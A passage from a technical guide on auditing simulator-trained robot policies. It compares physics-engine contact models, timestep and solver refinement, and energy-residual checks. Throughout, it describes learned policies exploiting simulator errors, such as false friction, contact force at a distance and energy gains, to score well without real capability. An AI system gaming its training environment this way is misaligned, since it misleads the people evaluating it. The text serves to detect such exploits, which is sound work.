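Together they form a nonlinear complementarity problem (NCP), which is hard to solve quickly and reliably. Most engines therefore relax at least one condition, and each choice produces its own kind of false behaviour:

| Contact model | Engines | What it relaxes | False behaviour |
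|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity (LCP) | Bullet, PhysX, ODE, DART | Coulomb's law and maximum dissipation | Grip depends on direction |
| Cone complementarity (CCP) | MuJoCo, newer versions of Drake | Signorini condition | Sliding bodies push each other at a distance |
| RaiSim's own model | RaiSim | Maximum dissipation | Friction points slightly the wrong way and removes too little energy |
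| Full NCP | Mainly research code | Nothing | None from the model, but the solver may stop too early |

The linear family replaces the round limit on friction with a four-sided pyramid, because flat sides keep the equations linear. In Le Lidec and colleagues' formulation, friction along a diagonal can reach $\sqrt{2}\,\mu\lambda_N$, or 41% more than Coulomb's law allows. In their test, a cube that started sliding along one axis veered to the side. A walking policy could exploit the same error by turning its feet so that it always pushes along a diagonal.

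In the cone family, the contact force can persist while the bodies move apart, as long as they are also sliding. The gap over which it acts is

$$d = h\,\mu\,\|c_T\|,$$

where $h$ is the physics step. For a foot that slides at 1 metre per second with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a 5-millisecond step, the gap is 4 millimetres. A shuffling gait could carry some of the robot's weight on a foot that has not reached the ground. The gap shrinks with the timestep and disappears when nothing slides, and Le Lidec and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether it matters in robotics.

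MuJoCo also makes its contacts slightly soft, to keep the equations solvable and the answer unique. The numerical problem, not the material, determines how soft they are. The softness also applies to friction, so there is no true static friction. When Le Lidec and colleagues pushed a standing four-legged robot sideways in a simulation with soft contacts, its feet oscillated slightly when they should have stayed still.

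RaiSim restores the Signorini condition but violates the third condition. In the sliding-cube test, its energy loss was closer to the correct value than the cone model's, but the cube still slid too fast. Only the full NCP closely matched the theoretical curve.

Solvers also add their own errors. A cube resting on four corners has more unknown contact forces than its motion can determine, so two corners can push against each other without moving the cube. Solvers that handle one contact at a time, such as the projected Gauss-Seidel method that Bullet, PhysX, ODE and DART commonly use, tend to leave these jamming forces in the result. The forces do not change the motion of a rigid cube, so a policy can't gain speed from them. But a policy that reads simulated force sensors, or a reward that penalises high contact forces, then uses values that a real sensor would not measure. In RaiSim's model,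 the jamming forces persist even while the cube slides.

The same solvers that handle contacts one at a time perform poorly when a heavy body rests on a light one. In an extreme test with a one-tonne body on a one-gram body, they reached their iteration limit with the contact conditions still violated, while solvers that treat all contacts together handled the test. So if an auditor compares PhysX with Bullet, both engines may well fail on the same heavy-on-light grasp.

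Whether a second contact model reveals anything also depends on the motion. Le Lidec and colleagues ran one walking controller for the small four-legged robot Solo-12 under several contact models. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the robot's speed was nearly the same under all of them, because the feet mostly stuck and the models treat sticking in the same way. On bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3, the speeds under RaiSim's model and the cone model soon diverged from the speed under the full NCP. Testing a policy in a second engine on flat, high-friction ground therefore reveals little, since almost any contact model would give a similar result. To expose an exploit of false friction, the auditor has to include surfaces on which the robot slips.

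Le Lidec and colleagues rewrote all the solvers inside one program with the same collision code, which isolates the contact model well, although the released engines may behave a little differently. An engine's name doesn't always identify its contact model. According to a 2021 test, Drake used a nonlinear spring and damper at each contact, but Le Lidec and colleagues place its newer solver in the same family as MuJoCo's. An auditor who pairs MuJoCo with Drake needs to check the Drake version, since the newer solver, like MuJoCo's, can produce force at a distance.

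### What different engines have in common

Two engines from different families can still share most of what they assume about the robot:

1. Rigid links. None of the contact models in the table lets a shin or a forearm flex.
2. Coulomb friction, usually with one coefficient for each pair of surfaces. The engines enforce the law with different accuracy, but none of them supplies a different law for rubber that grips better when warm.
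3. The robot description file. If the file gives the torso two kilograms too little, a converter carries the error into every engine. The standard check on a port would not notice, because the upward forces from the ground would add up to the same wrong weight.
4. The actuator model, including any impossible torque that a careful port copies from the training simulator.
5. Simplified collision shapes. The common collision algorithms work on convex shapes, so developers wrap or divide up anything hollow. If the shape for a mug fills in its opening, no engine that loads it will let a finger go inside.
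6. Code. In 2023 Le Lidec and colleagues listed the collision library libccd as part of MuJoCo, Drake, Bullet and ODE. DART can use the collision code from Bullet or ODE.

Some of this shared code isn't obvious from product names. Newton can run MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, as its solver. Moving a policy from MuJoCo to Newton in that configuration mostly tests the conversion and the difference in numerical precision, because the contact equations are nearly the same. PhysX computes the motion in both Udacity's driving simulator and Isaac Sim, although they look like unrelated programs.

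Recorded impacts show that engines with quite different contact models can also make the same errors. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, used 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They tuned friction, stiffness and damping separately in Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet until each engine reproduced the tosses as well as it could, with these results:

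| Engine | Average position error (% of cube width) | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5° | 0.36 |

All three engines captured the general motion of the tossed cube, including impacts with hardly any bounce. But all three simulated some of the same tosses poorly, and on those tosses, agreement between the engines would have been no evidence that they were right. Acosta and colleagues could not find a property that cleanly separated these tosses from the rest, though many involved an edge or corner striking the table with friction. The engines also generally failed to reproduce bounce. Sometimes a simulated cube slid to a stop where the real one bounced and landed on another face.

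Acosta and colleagues measured a friction coefficient of 0.18 directly by tilting the table surface. No engine fitted the tosses best at that value, and the best values differ from each other by a factor of 3.6. Each engine needed a somewhat wrong coefficient to compensate for errors elsewhere in its contact model. Setting the same coefficient in two engines therefore does not guarantee that they simulate the same physics. Fitting each engine separately may hide an error that returns when the robot moves differently from the recordings.

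The second experiment used 22 recorded jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot about the size of a person. Acosta and colleagues started Drake and MuJoCo from the robot's state just before landing, fed in the measured motor torques and compared the next 50 milliseconds with the recording. Both engines matched the vertical speed of the pelvis closely. But when Cassie landed on its heels, both made the simulated robot twist more sharply than the real one had. Acosta and colleagues suggest this may be because a real foot touches the ground over a patch, which resists twisting, while both engines represented the contact as separate points that can't. A policy that relied on twisting easily about a planted heel could work in both engines and fail on the robot.

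These results date from 2021, and the engines have changed since. The Cassie test excluded Bullet because that engine had no built-in way to represent the inertia of the spinning motors. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) partly fills this gap by using an engine with rigid contacts to predict impacts between a real robot and its surroundings. In some trials, the robot's controller receives the speed that the engine predicts for just after an impact, and in others it receives a deliberately altered speed. If the engine is right, the controller should make the smallest corrections when it receives the unaltered prediction.

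### What a pass is worth

Independently written programs can also share errors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently and the system takes a vote on the outputs, on the assumption that the versions will rarely fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program, and each version ran on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, far more often than independent errors would produce. The programmers had worked separately, but from the same specification, and they tended to find the same cases difficult.

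Physics engines have even more in common than those programs, since they may share code and input files as well as a textbook. Independence would therefore be a generous assumption. A simple calculation shows how much it matters. All the numbers in it are made up for illustration:

- Before the test, the chance that a policy depends on a physics exploit is 30%.
- An honest policy passes in the second engine 95% of the time.
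- A policy with an exploit specific to the training engine passes 10% of the time.
- A policy whose exploit relies on an assumption that both engines share always passes.

If $s$ is the share of exploits that rely on shared assumptions, the chance that a policy has an exploit after it passes is

$$P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3\,\bigl(s + 0.1(1-s)\bigr)}{0.3\,\bigl(s + 0.1(1-s)\bigr) + 0.7 \times 0.95}.$$

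If the simulators share no exploits, a pass lowers the risk that the policy relies on one from 30% to $0.03/0.695$, or about 4%. If they share half of the exploits, the same pass lowers the risk only to $0.165/0.83$, or about 20%. The auditor can't tell from the score which case applies.

A third engine with the same assumptions as the first two, but its own independent faults, doesn't help much when the engines share many exploits. If half of the exploits are shared, a second pass lowers the risk only from 19.9% to 19.3%, because nearly all the remaining exploits are ones that no further engine of this kind can catch. If none are shared, a second pass lowers the risk from 4% to about 0.5%.

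Nobody has measured $s$ for real policies, and it surely varies with the kind of exploit. It should be low for energy gained from one engine's integration error. It is 1 by definition for effects that every simulator in use omits, and close to 1 for copied actuator errors. Wall sliding had a high $s$ among the navigation simulators of its time, although any of their developers could have changed the collision rule that caused it.

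A developer whose policy fails in the second engine can reply that the engine is at fault. Sometimes this will be true, since every commonly used contact model relaxes some part of the physics. In the calculation, a faulty second engine lowers the pass rate of honest policies. If that rate is 95% and half the exploits are shared, a failure raises the chance of an exploit from 30% to 79%. If the rate is only 50%, the auditor learns very little from the test, because the chance of an exploit is 28% after a failure and 32% after a pass. A pass slightly raises the chance because exploits, half of which always pass, now pass slightly more often than honest policies do.

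So the reply justifies running a control policy to measure how often honest policies pass, but it doesn't justify ignoring the failure. The auditor can also test the reply. If the second engine is at fault, correcting the suspected error there should let the policy succeed. Such repairs can even change which of two policies scores higher, so the auditor should rescore the control policy after each one. When both engines look sound and still disagree, more simulation is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

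Real measurements can show whether the assumptions the engines share are wrong. Many of these measurements don't require running the new policy on the robot. A tilt test gives the friction between two surfaces, a scale gives the mass of a link, and recorded tosses show how an object bounces and slides. In the example where half the exploits are shared, suppose such measurements expose half of the shared ones and raise no false alarms. The risk after a pass then falls from 20% to about 12%, a far larger drop than the third engine gave.

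The measurement has to cover the motion in question. Cassie's feet hardly slipped in the recorded jumps, so almost any friction value fitted the data, which therefore could not have been used to confirm a gait that depends on sliding. Full comparisons on a robot take much longer. Kadian and colleagues estimated about 40 hours of driving for their 405 real runs, with a slow wheeled robot that could bump into cardboard boxes without harm. For a humanoid, it makes sense to spend the first hours measuring whatever the suspicious movement relies on.

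## Rerunning at finer timesteps and stricter solver settings

Some numerical errors can be detected without a second engine or a robot. The training engine solves its equations approximately, and its accuracy improves when the physics step is shorter or the solver runs for longer. If a policy's success depends on the approximation error, the policy should succeed less often as that error shrinks.

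The auditor halves the physics step two or three times, for example from 4 milliseconds to 2, 1 and 0.5, and runs the policy closed-loop at each setting from the same starting states. The policy keeps acting at its original rate, and every delay, gain and contact property keeps its physical value. The auditor then compares the distributions of speed, success and falls across settings.

The test rarely takes enough computing time to justify skipping it. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015) timed MuJoCo, the engine they develop, on a desktop processor. It simulated a humanoid with 25 degrees of freedom at about 14,500 physics steps a second. At that rate, 200 ten-second episodes with a 1-millisecond step take under two and a half minutes, not counting the policy's own computation.

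Coarse timesteps can also change which contacts happen. The *integration parameters* page in the manual for Rapier, an open-source physics engine, warns that large steps make the engine's linear approximations less accurate and can make it miss collisions. A foot moving at 5 metres per second travels 2 centimetres in a 4-millisecond step, far enough to pass through a thin plate between two collision checks.

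### Why one trajectory is not enough

Comparing one run at a 4-millisecond timestep with one at 1 millisecond reveals very little. Small differences build up at each contact, as they do between engines, and within a few strides the two robots move differently. Erez and colleagues point out that once two runs diverge, further differences may be physically correct, especially if the system is close to chaotic.

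They therefore compared short pieces of trajectory. They computed a reference trajectory with a timestep of 1/64 of a millisecond, restarted the engine from points along it with a larger timestep, and measured how far the bodies strayed from the reference over a short interval. They averaged each result over ten pieces. An auditor can run the same comparison around one suspicious contact.

To test a whole policy, the auditor compares a few hundred episodes at each step size. It helps to run the original step size twice, shifting every starting joint angle by a millionth of a radian the second time. The difference between those two sets comes from chaos and chance, so a difference between step sizes matters only if it is clearly larger than that. A policy serving as an experimental control should go through the same reruns.

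### Settings that change with the step

Many settings are numbers per physics step. If the auditor changes the step and leaves these numbers alone, the modelled robot changes too. The table uses illustrative starting values:

| Setting | At a 4 ms step | Same number at a 1 ms step | Number that preserves the physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics steps per control step | 5 (policy acts every 20 ms) | Policy acts every 5 ms | 20 |
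| Actuator delay, counted in steps | 2 (8 ms) | 2 ms | 8 |
| Share of joint speed kept each step | 0.99 (8% left after a second) | 0.004% left after a second | 0.9975 |
| Share of an overlap removed each step | 20% (a 1 mm overlap separates at 0.05 m/s) | 0.2 m/s | 5% |
| Solver tolerance, as an impulse | 0.001 N s (a force of 0.25 N) | 1 N | 0.00025 N s |

The damping row resembles Bullet's built-in joint damping, whose parameter Erez and colleagues describe as roughly the fraction of speed that a joint keeps into the next step. The overlap row is a common way to stop penetration from growing. The engine adds a separation speed equal to the overlap times a coefficient, and Le Lidec and colleagues give that coefficient as proportional to $1/h$, where $h$ is the physics step. Rapier's source file *integration parameters* also divides its correction fraction $e$ by the step, and a comment in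 the file gives the equivalent contact stiffness as

$$k = \frac{4\zeta^2 m}{h^2\,(1/e - 1)^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the damping ratio and $m$ the effective mass at the contact. Halving the step with $e$ unchanged makes the contact four times as stiff. A policy that then fails may have met a harder floor, and its failure would be no evidence about integration error.

MuJoCo can describe a contact by a time constant in seconds and a damping ratio, which carry over more safely. *MuJoCo Integration*, a guide to running MuJoCo inside the Newton engine, gives defaults of 0.02 seconds and 1.0. Newton uses these defaults if its own stiffness or damping value is zero or negative, so the auditor should check which values MuJoCo received.

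Changing the timestep also changes how MuJoCo's actuators behave. According to the *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation, a command to an actuator with internal state affects the acceleration one physics step later unless the user enables "actearly". Reducing the timestep from 4 milliseconds to 1 therefore removes 3 milliseconds of delay. The simplest actuator filter also moves a fraction $h/T$ of the way to its command at each step, where $h$ is the timestep and $T$ is the filter's time constant, so it overshoots when $T$ is shorter than $h$. The "filterexact" alternative uses the exact solution and stays stable at any timestep.

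### Extrapolating to a step of zero

If the numerical error shrinks smoothly, a measured quantity $Q$, such as average speed, follows

$$Q(h) = Q_0 + C h^p,$$

where $Q_0$ is the value at a step of zero, $C$ sets the size of the error and $p$ is the order of convergence. Runs at $h$, $h/2$ and $h/4$ determine the three unknowns:

$$p = \log_2\frac{Q(h)-Q(h/2)}{Q(h/2)-Q(h/4)}, \qquad Q_0 = Q(h/4) - \frac{Q(h/2)-Q(h/4)}{2^p-1}.$$

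Suppose a policy runs at 3.0, 2.2 and 1.8 metres per second with steps of 4, 2 and 1 milliseconds. Successive speeds differ by 0.8 and 0.4, so the order of convergence is $p = \log_2 2 = 1$ and the speed extrapolated to a zero timestep is $Q_0 = 1.8 - 0.4 = 1.4$ metres per second. The remaining 1.6 of the original 3.0 metres per second, just over half, came from the coarse step.

An order near 1 is normal during contact. Erez and colleagues explain that all the engines they compared advance contacts with a first-order method. MuJoCo's fourth-order integrator was orders of magnitude more accurate in smooth motion, but lost this advantage once bodies touched.

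Three measurements always fit three unknowns, so a fourth run is needed to test the fit. For this policy, the formula predicts 1.6 metres per second at a timestep of 0.5 milliseconds. If the measured speed is still 1.8, the error had already stopped shrinking and the limit is probably near 1.8. Extrapolation also magnifies sampling noise. With $p$ fixed at 1, the estimated limit is $2Q(h/4) - Q(h/2)$, and its standard error is about 2.2 times that of each average.

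The formula can fail badly when the steps are too coarse. The mass on a spring used to explain Sims's twitching swimmers is a useful check because a frictionless spring should keep its starting energy. For a 5-hertz spring, the simple Euler method multiplies the energy after one second by 50 with a 4-millisecond step, 7.2 with a 2-millisecond step and 2.7 with a 1-millisecond step. The formula then gives an order of 3.3 and a limit of 2.2, when both should be 1. The computed energy grows exponentially here, so it is better to fit its logarithm, which gives an order of 1.0 and a limit of 0.98 times the starting energy. If a contact-heavy simulation appears to converge much faster than first order, the auditor should suspect the fit and refine the timestep further.

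The formula also has no solution if the two differences have opposite signs. It suits success rates poorly because they can change abruptly. A jump that clears a ledge by a centimetre with a 4-millisecond timestep may fall short when the timestep is halved, taking the success rate from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Fitting the formula to jump height instead avoids this.

### How fine a step has to be

The timestep at which numerical errors become serious varies widely between engines. Erez and colleagues simulated an arm and hand with 35 degrees of freedom grasping a capsule and swinging it about, with fixed springs and dampers driving the fingers. The largest timestep at which the hand still held the capsule at the end was 16 ms in MuJoCo, 2 ms in PhysX, 1/4 ms in ODE and 1/32 ms in Bullet. The largest and smallest values differ by a factor of about 500, although each is accurate only to a factor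 of two.

Erez and colleagues developed MuJoCo and acknowledge that they had an interest in this result. The two engines also handled the fingers' damping differently. MuJoCo computed it implicitly, which is more stable, while Bullet used explicit damping torques based on the current speed. An explicit damper with coefficient $B$ acting on an inertia $I$ becomes unstable when the timestep $h$ exceeds $2I/B$. The model used a $B$ of 0.005 newton metre seconds per radian, so for a fingertip with an inertia of $10^{-6}$ kg m² (an assumed but plausible figure), the limit is 0.4 milliseconds. The damper may therefore account for part of Bullet's poor result.

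Every engine tested held the capsule when the timestep was small enough (Havok was left out for lack of a working joint controller). A grasp could therefore work in MuJoCo at 1 millisecond but fail in ODE at the same timestep purely because of numerical error in ODE. An auditor who sees a policy fail in a second engine should shorten the timestep there before suspecting an exploit. The engines have changed since 2015, so their current limits need to be measured again.

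A finer step does not always bring a simulation closer to rigid contact. In *Dojo* (2022), Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues dropped a simulated Atlas humanoid onto a flat floor in MuJoCo and in their own engine, also called Dojo. The MuJoCo simulation failed with a 100-millisecond step. The feet sank 28 millimetres into the floor with a 10-millisecond step and 46 millimetres with a 1-millisecond step. In Dojo, the feet stayed above the floor by a negligible amount at all three step sizes.

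If the penetration had been purely a timestep error, it should have shrunk. More likely, most of it came from MuJoCo's deliberately soft contacts, and the 10-millisecond step was too coarse to compute their compression accurately. This fits Abuelsamen's general point that penetration depth depends on the chosen contact softness and is not fixed by the engine. A policy that benefits from sinking its feet into the floor could therefore pass a timestep test, or even do better at the finer step.

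### Solver iterations and tolerance

Contact forces can be wrong at any timestep if the solver stops too early. Le Lidec and colleagues separate this error from errors caused by the contact model and the timestep, and they vary the solver's tolerance and the timestep independently. SimBenchmark, an engine comparison by the developers of RaiSim, also distinguishes solver error from timestep error.

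An iterative solver repeatedly improves a guess at the forces. It stops when the remaining violation of the contact equations, called the residual, falls below a tolerance, or when it reaches an iteration limit. If each iteration leaves a fraction $\rho$ of the error, $n$ iterations leave $\rho^n$. Fifty iterations leave 0.5% of the error when $\rho$ is 0.9, but 61% when $\rho$ is 0.99. An iteration limit that works for walking can therefore be far too low for light fingers holding a heavy tool, where the error shrinks more slowly.

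The auditor should test the solver first, at the original physics step, by raising the iteration limit and tightening the tolerance until the policy's scores stop changing. During these runs, the auditor should record the residual and how often the solver reaches its iteration limit. The auditor should then keep the strict settings while shortening the step, because changing both at once would make solver error hard to separate from timestep error. Solvers commonly start from the previous step's forces, so halving the step with a fixed iteration count also doubles how many times the solver refines those forces per simulated second.

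The tolerance also has to allow the same force error at every timestep. An impulse is a force multiplied by the timestep, so a fixed impulse tolerance allows larger force errors as the timestep shrinks (last row of the table). Le Lidec and colleagues convert impulses to forces before solving, which makes their tolerance independent of the timestep.

The number of iterations needed depends on the algorithm. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the Newton solver usually needs about 5 and rarely more than 20, and a tolerance of around $10^{-10}$ is suggested. Projected Gauss-Seidel makes rapid progress at first and then slows down, but the documentation describes ten sweeps as practically exact for typical robots. Le Lidec and colleagues tested a version of projected Gauss-Seidel for fully rigid contacts on a robot walking over bumpy, slippery ground, and it sometimes reached its iteration limit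 before converging. MuJoCo's soft contacts make the equations easier to solve, which may explain much of the difference.

Some settings that look like stricter solving change the equations. In MuJoCo, switching the friction limit from a pyramid to a round cone gives the solver a different problem. So does the "Noslip" option, which adjusts the friction forces after the main solver has finished. MuJoCo's guide calls it an ad hoc mechanism whose result no longer solves any well-defined problem. Both changes can be worth trying, but neither measures solver error. More iterations can also increase the speed of a false ejection, because the solver enforces the mistaken separation more completely.

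### Errors that survive refinement

Shorter steps and stricter solver settings bring the simulation closer to the exact solution of the engine's equations, so an exploit that depends on an error in those equations keeps working. In 2015, PhysX and Havok ignored Coriolis forces, which matter when a robot moves several joints quickly at once. A policy that gained from the missing forces would have kept its advantage at every step size. Erez and colleagues' short-piece comparison would also have missed this, because it compares each engine only with itself.

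A result can stay nearly the same across timesteps and still be wrong. When Le Lidec and colleagues dragged a simulated cube across a plane using different timesteps, the cube's energy under RaiSim's contact model hardly differed between them, even though the model removes too little energy during sliding.

Refinement has a less clear-cut effect on contacts that push sliding bodies at a distance. In the basic cone model, the gap shrinks with the timestep, so refinement removes the error. But MuJoCo defines its contact equations in continuous time, and under those equations a contact can keep pushing while the bodies separate, so a shorter step may not remove the effect. MuJoCo's documentation describes this as realistic for soft materials, since an object pressed into a soft surface should rise a little when it starts to slide. That justification is reasonable for a rubber foot but weak for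 steel on concrete.

### Policies fitted to one timestep

A policy that doesn't exploit the physics can still fail at a finer timestep because it has learned the exact timing of the original one. Testing at a slightly coarser timestep helps identify these cases. With a 20-millisecond control step, the auditor can change the physics step from 4 milliseconds to 5. A policy that exploits timestep error will often perform better at 5 milliseconds, unless the simulation becomes unstable, while a policy fitted to 4 milliseconds should perform worse at both finer and coarser steps.

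The auditor can also train the policy a little more at a 1-millisecond timestep. If it regains its speed with the same movement, the movement did not depend on the error. If it doesn't, an exploit is more likely, although brief retraining can fail for other reasons.

Short action replays give more direct evidence because the policy's reactions cannot affect the result. The auditor starts just before the suspicious movement and applies the same motor torques over the same length of time, once with a 4-millisecond step and once with a 1-millisecond step. If the robot gains the extra speed only with the 4-millisecond step, the policy's timing cannot be the cause.

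## Accounting for energy in a rollout

Shortening the timestep cannot remove errors in the engine's equations, and some of these errors give a robot energy that its motors did not supply. An auditor can look for this energy in the log of a single rollout, without rerunning the policy, by comparing the change in mechanical energy at each physics step with the work put in minus the energy lost.

### The account for one physics step

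The account has the form

$$\Delta K + \Delta V_g + \Delta V_e = W_{\text{act}} + W_{\text{ext}} - D + R,$$

where $K$, $V_g$ and $V_e$ are the kinetic, gravitational and elastic energy, $W_{\text{act}}$ is the work of the actuators, $W_{\text{ext}}$ is any other work from outside, and $D$ is the energy lost to dissipation, which is never negative. The remainder $R$ is the energy residual. A positive residual means that the bodies gained energy from no recorded source.

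| Term | How to obtain it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | $\tfrac12 v^\top M v$ from the engine's mass matrix, plus any loose objects | Leaving out the motors' rotors |
| Gravitational energy | Mass × $g$ × height of each body's centre of mass | Reading heights from one step earlier than the speeds |
| Elastic energy | $\tfrac12 k x^2$ for each physical spring in the model | Adding the simulated spring that drives a joint, whose work already counts as actuator work |
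| Actuator work | Applied torque × joint speed × time | Using the commanded torque |
| Other external work | Pushes, moving platforms, states that a script sets directly | Forgetting the script |
| Dissipation | Joint friction and damping, plus the energy that contacts remove | Counting a contact as a supply of energy |

The energy calculation has to use the torque that the actuator model applied. If a policy commands 100 newton metres at a joint turning at 5 radians per second, and the model caps the torque at 60, the joint receives 6 joules over a 20-millisecond control step. Using the commanded torque would record 10 joules, and the extra 4 could hide a 4-joule gain from a simulator error.

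Actuator work must also be signed, because a braking motor removes energy from the robot. *Energy-Regularized Imitation Learning for Force- and Work-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2026) computes joint work from simulated torques as an absolute measure of effort, which suits its purpose of training arms to waste less energy. If a motor does 10 joules of work raising a load and absorbs 10 joules lowering it, this measure gives 20 joules, but the net work in the energy account is zero.

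Summing the work within a step takes some care. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, point out that torque times joint displacement gives the exact work over an interval of any length, provided that the torque stays constant and the position sensor sits at the motor. In simulation, the spring that drives a joint usually changes its torque at every physics step, so the auditor has to sum over physics steps and not control steps. The engine's update rule also matters. Under the common rule that moves a joint with its new velocity, the work that matches the change in kinetic energy uses the average of the old and new velocities:

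$$W_{\text{act}} = h\,\tau^\top\,\frac{v_t + v_{t+1}}{2}.$$

When a joint accelerates from rest under constant torque for five physics steps, torque times displacement is 20% more than the kinetic energy it gains. The averaged formula gives the exact gain.

Contacts are the easiest part of the account to get wrong. A contact can remove energy or store it briefly, but it has no motor to supply more. The energy it removes therefore belongs in $D$, and any net energy it adds in the simulation has to stay in the residual. If the auditor instead used the logged contact forces to compute the work done at each contact and added it to the right-hand side, the account would balance even for the can that PhysX threw out of its basket, which gained 2.4 joules.

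### A hopper that gains height

If the dissipation is hard to compute, the auditor can set it to zero and still get a lower limit on the residual. Take a 10-kilogram hopping robot that rises 5 centimetres higher on its next bounce. Between the two peaks it has gained

$$10 \times 9.81 \times 0.05 \approx 4.9 \text{ joules}.$$

Suppose a simulated robot's mechanical energy rises by 4.9 joules between takeoff and the end of its landing. Its motors did 3 joules of net work in that time, and nothing else pushed it. At least 1.9 joules are therefore unexplained, even if the robot lost no energy to friction or the landing. If the landing and the joints removed 2 joules, the unexplained energy is 3.9 joules, which is more than the motors supplied.

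Measuring from peak to peak removes vertical speed from the calculation but not the other forms of energy. A hopper that slowed from 1.0 to 0.79 metres per second horizontally would have released 1.9 joules, which would explain the gap without a physics exploit. Energy from a leg spring still compressed at the first peak, or from a spinning body, could also explain it.

### Setting the alarm level

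No physics engine's energy account balances perfectly, so the auditor must first measure the residual when nothing is wrong. Passive tests are good for this because the motors do no work. In one, the auditor switches the motors off and lets the robot collapse onto the floor. Its total energy should never rise during the fall or after impact. In another, an undamped arm swings from a fixed base, and its total energy should stay constant.

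A dropped body is the simplest test, and its result can be predicted. Under the update rule above, a freely moving body loses

$$\tfrac12\, m\, g^2 h^2$$

of energy at every physics step, whether it is rising or falling. For the 10-kilogram hopper and a 4-millisecond step, that is 7.7 millijoules per step, or 1.9 joules for each second in the air. (The match with the hopper's 1.9 joules is a coincidence, and this error has the opposite sign.) A larger loss, or any gain, points to a mistake in the log or the engine.

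A slow lift can reveal an error in the actuator term that passive tests cannot. Raising a 10-kilogram weight by 10 centimetres takes 9.8 joules, so the work calculated from the recorded torques should equal that figure plus the energy the joints lose to friction.

The alarm threshold should be a number of joules, set separately for flight, stance and impact, rather than a fixed percentage. *PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulation code written by AI models, allows a 5% error in its conservation checks, which is reasonable for finding code that is grossly wrong. But the hopper at a height of 1 metre has 98 joules of gravitational energy, and 5% of that is 4.9 joules, the entire gain in the example. Measuring heights from a different zero would also change the tolerance.

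In *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) base the threshold for a fault on how much a healthy system varies. They divide the trajectories of a reference simulator and a suspect one into 32 consecutive blocks each, compute how badly each block violates a physical law, and use a rank test to check whether the suspect's violations are larger. With no sensor noise added, the method detected all 15 planted faults, identified the violated law each time, and raised no false alarms.

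These were faults in small standard simulators, not exploits by a policy, but the same method can be used to audit a policy. The auditor can compare the new policy's residuals with those of a control policy on the same robot in the same engine. It is better to compare whole rollouts than blocks, since Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael warn that blocks from one trajectory are not independent and make false alarms more likely.

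### How well engines conserve energy

The normal residual depends heavily on the engine. Howell and colleagues simulated a free-floating humanoid, the "astronaut", without gravity, contacts, springs, damping or joint limits. They moved its joints at random for one second, then let it move freely for 100 seconds and measured its energy drift, using timesteps from 1 to 100 milliseconds. In MuJoCo, the energy drifted at every timestep. In Dojo, it oscillated slightly around a constant value, and smaller timesteps gave smaller oscillations.

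An auditor has to raise the alarm level for drift as the rollout gets longer, because drift keeps adding up, whereas a bounded oscillation largely cancels out. The astronaut never touches anything, so the test doesn't measure the contact errors that a walking or grasping policy is most likely to exploit.

Seabra, Lopes and Pereira (2023) included collisions in *Survey of Rigid Body Simulation with Extended Position Based Dynamics*. They compared the Unity game engine's version of PhysX, the Havok engine and their own implementation of position-based dynamics, a method that corrects positions first and then works out the velocities. In one test, a long, thin block bounced on a flat surface for 30 seconds. In PhysX, the block's energy rose continually until it was visibly bouncing higher. In Havok, the block gained energy briefly at times but lost energy overall. Seabra and colleagues suggest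 that this is because Havok detects when a rotation might add energy and uses the outcome with the least energy. With the position-based method, the energy stayed fairly stable, with mild gains.

The ranking changed with the task. In a chain of 100 capsules, the position-based method conserved energy best, but with 500 capsules it gained an enormous amount of energy, probably because one large position correction produced a huge velocity. PhysX did comparatively well on a swinging triple pendulum, where nothing collides. The survey tested game engines at game settings, and the researchers wrote one of the methods themselves, so the results don't transfer directly to a robotics simulator. Still, a robot's shins and forearms are also long and thin, so a policy that tumbles or lands on them in PhysX is worth checking closely.

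*GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the robotics simulators Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton with motion-capture recordings. Each simulator used the objects' measured properties and default values for all other settings. One measure was the share of its starting energy that an undamped pendulum lost by the end of the run, which an auditor can also use as a passive test. No simulator was faithful on every task, and some of the largest departures from the recordings occurred during sudden impacts. An alarm threshold based on a swinging arm may therefore be too low for a landing.

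### Finding where the energy came from

A total for the whole rollout doesn't identify the cause. The auditor plots the running sum of the residual, finds the physics steps where it climbs, and then splits the account at those steps. For each pair of touching bodies, the work of the contact over one step is

$$W_c = h\, f \cdot \frac{u_t + u_{t+1}}{2},$$

where $f$ is the contact force on one body and $u$ is that body's velocity relative to the other at the contact point. A normal landing gives a negative number and a perfectly elastic bounce gives zero. If the sum from first touch to separation is positive, that pair of bodies supplied energy it should not have had.

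The auditor can do the same for each joint, using the forces that stop it at its limits and hold its two links together. If no contact or joint supplied the energy, the remaining possible source is the integrator. To check it, the auditor adds up the work done by every force in the log, including contact forces, and compares the total with the change in energy. Any increase beyond that total came from the numerical update, as in Sims's twitching swimmers.

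Computing a separate residual for each physical law matters more than the choice of statistical test. When Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael applied a standard two-sample test to the same residuals their own method uses, it located the planted faults almost as well as their method did.

An auditor needs to sum energy over both short and long periods, because exploits show up on different timescales. An overlap that throws a body away appears as a spike in one or two physics steps, and averaging over a whole stride could hide it. A slow leak shows up only in a longer sum. Suppose a foot gains 0.01 joules at every 4-millisecond step while the ordinary error is about 0.05 joules in either direction. No single step looks unusual, but over one second the leak adds up to 2.5 joules, while the ordinary errors, if they are independent, mostly cancel and leave about 0.8.

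A whole gait cycle also allows a test that uses no contact forces. When a robot walks steadily on level ground, its energy at the end of a cycle equals its energy at the start, so with no outside work

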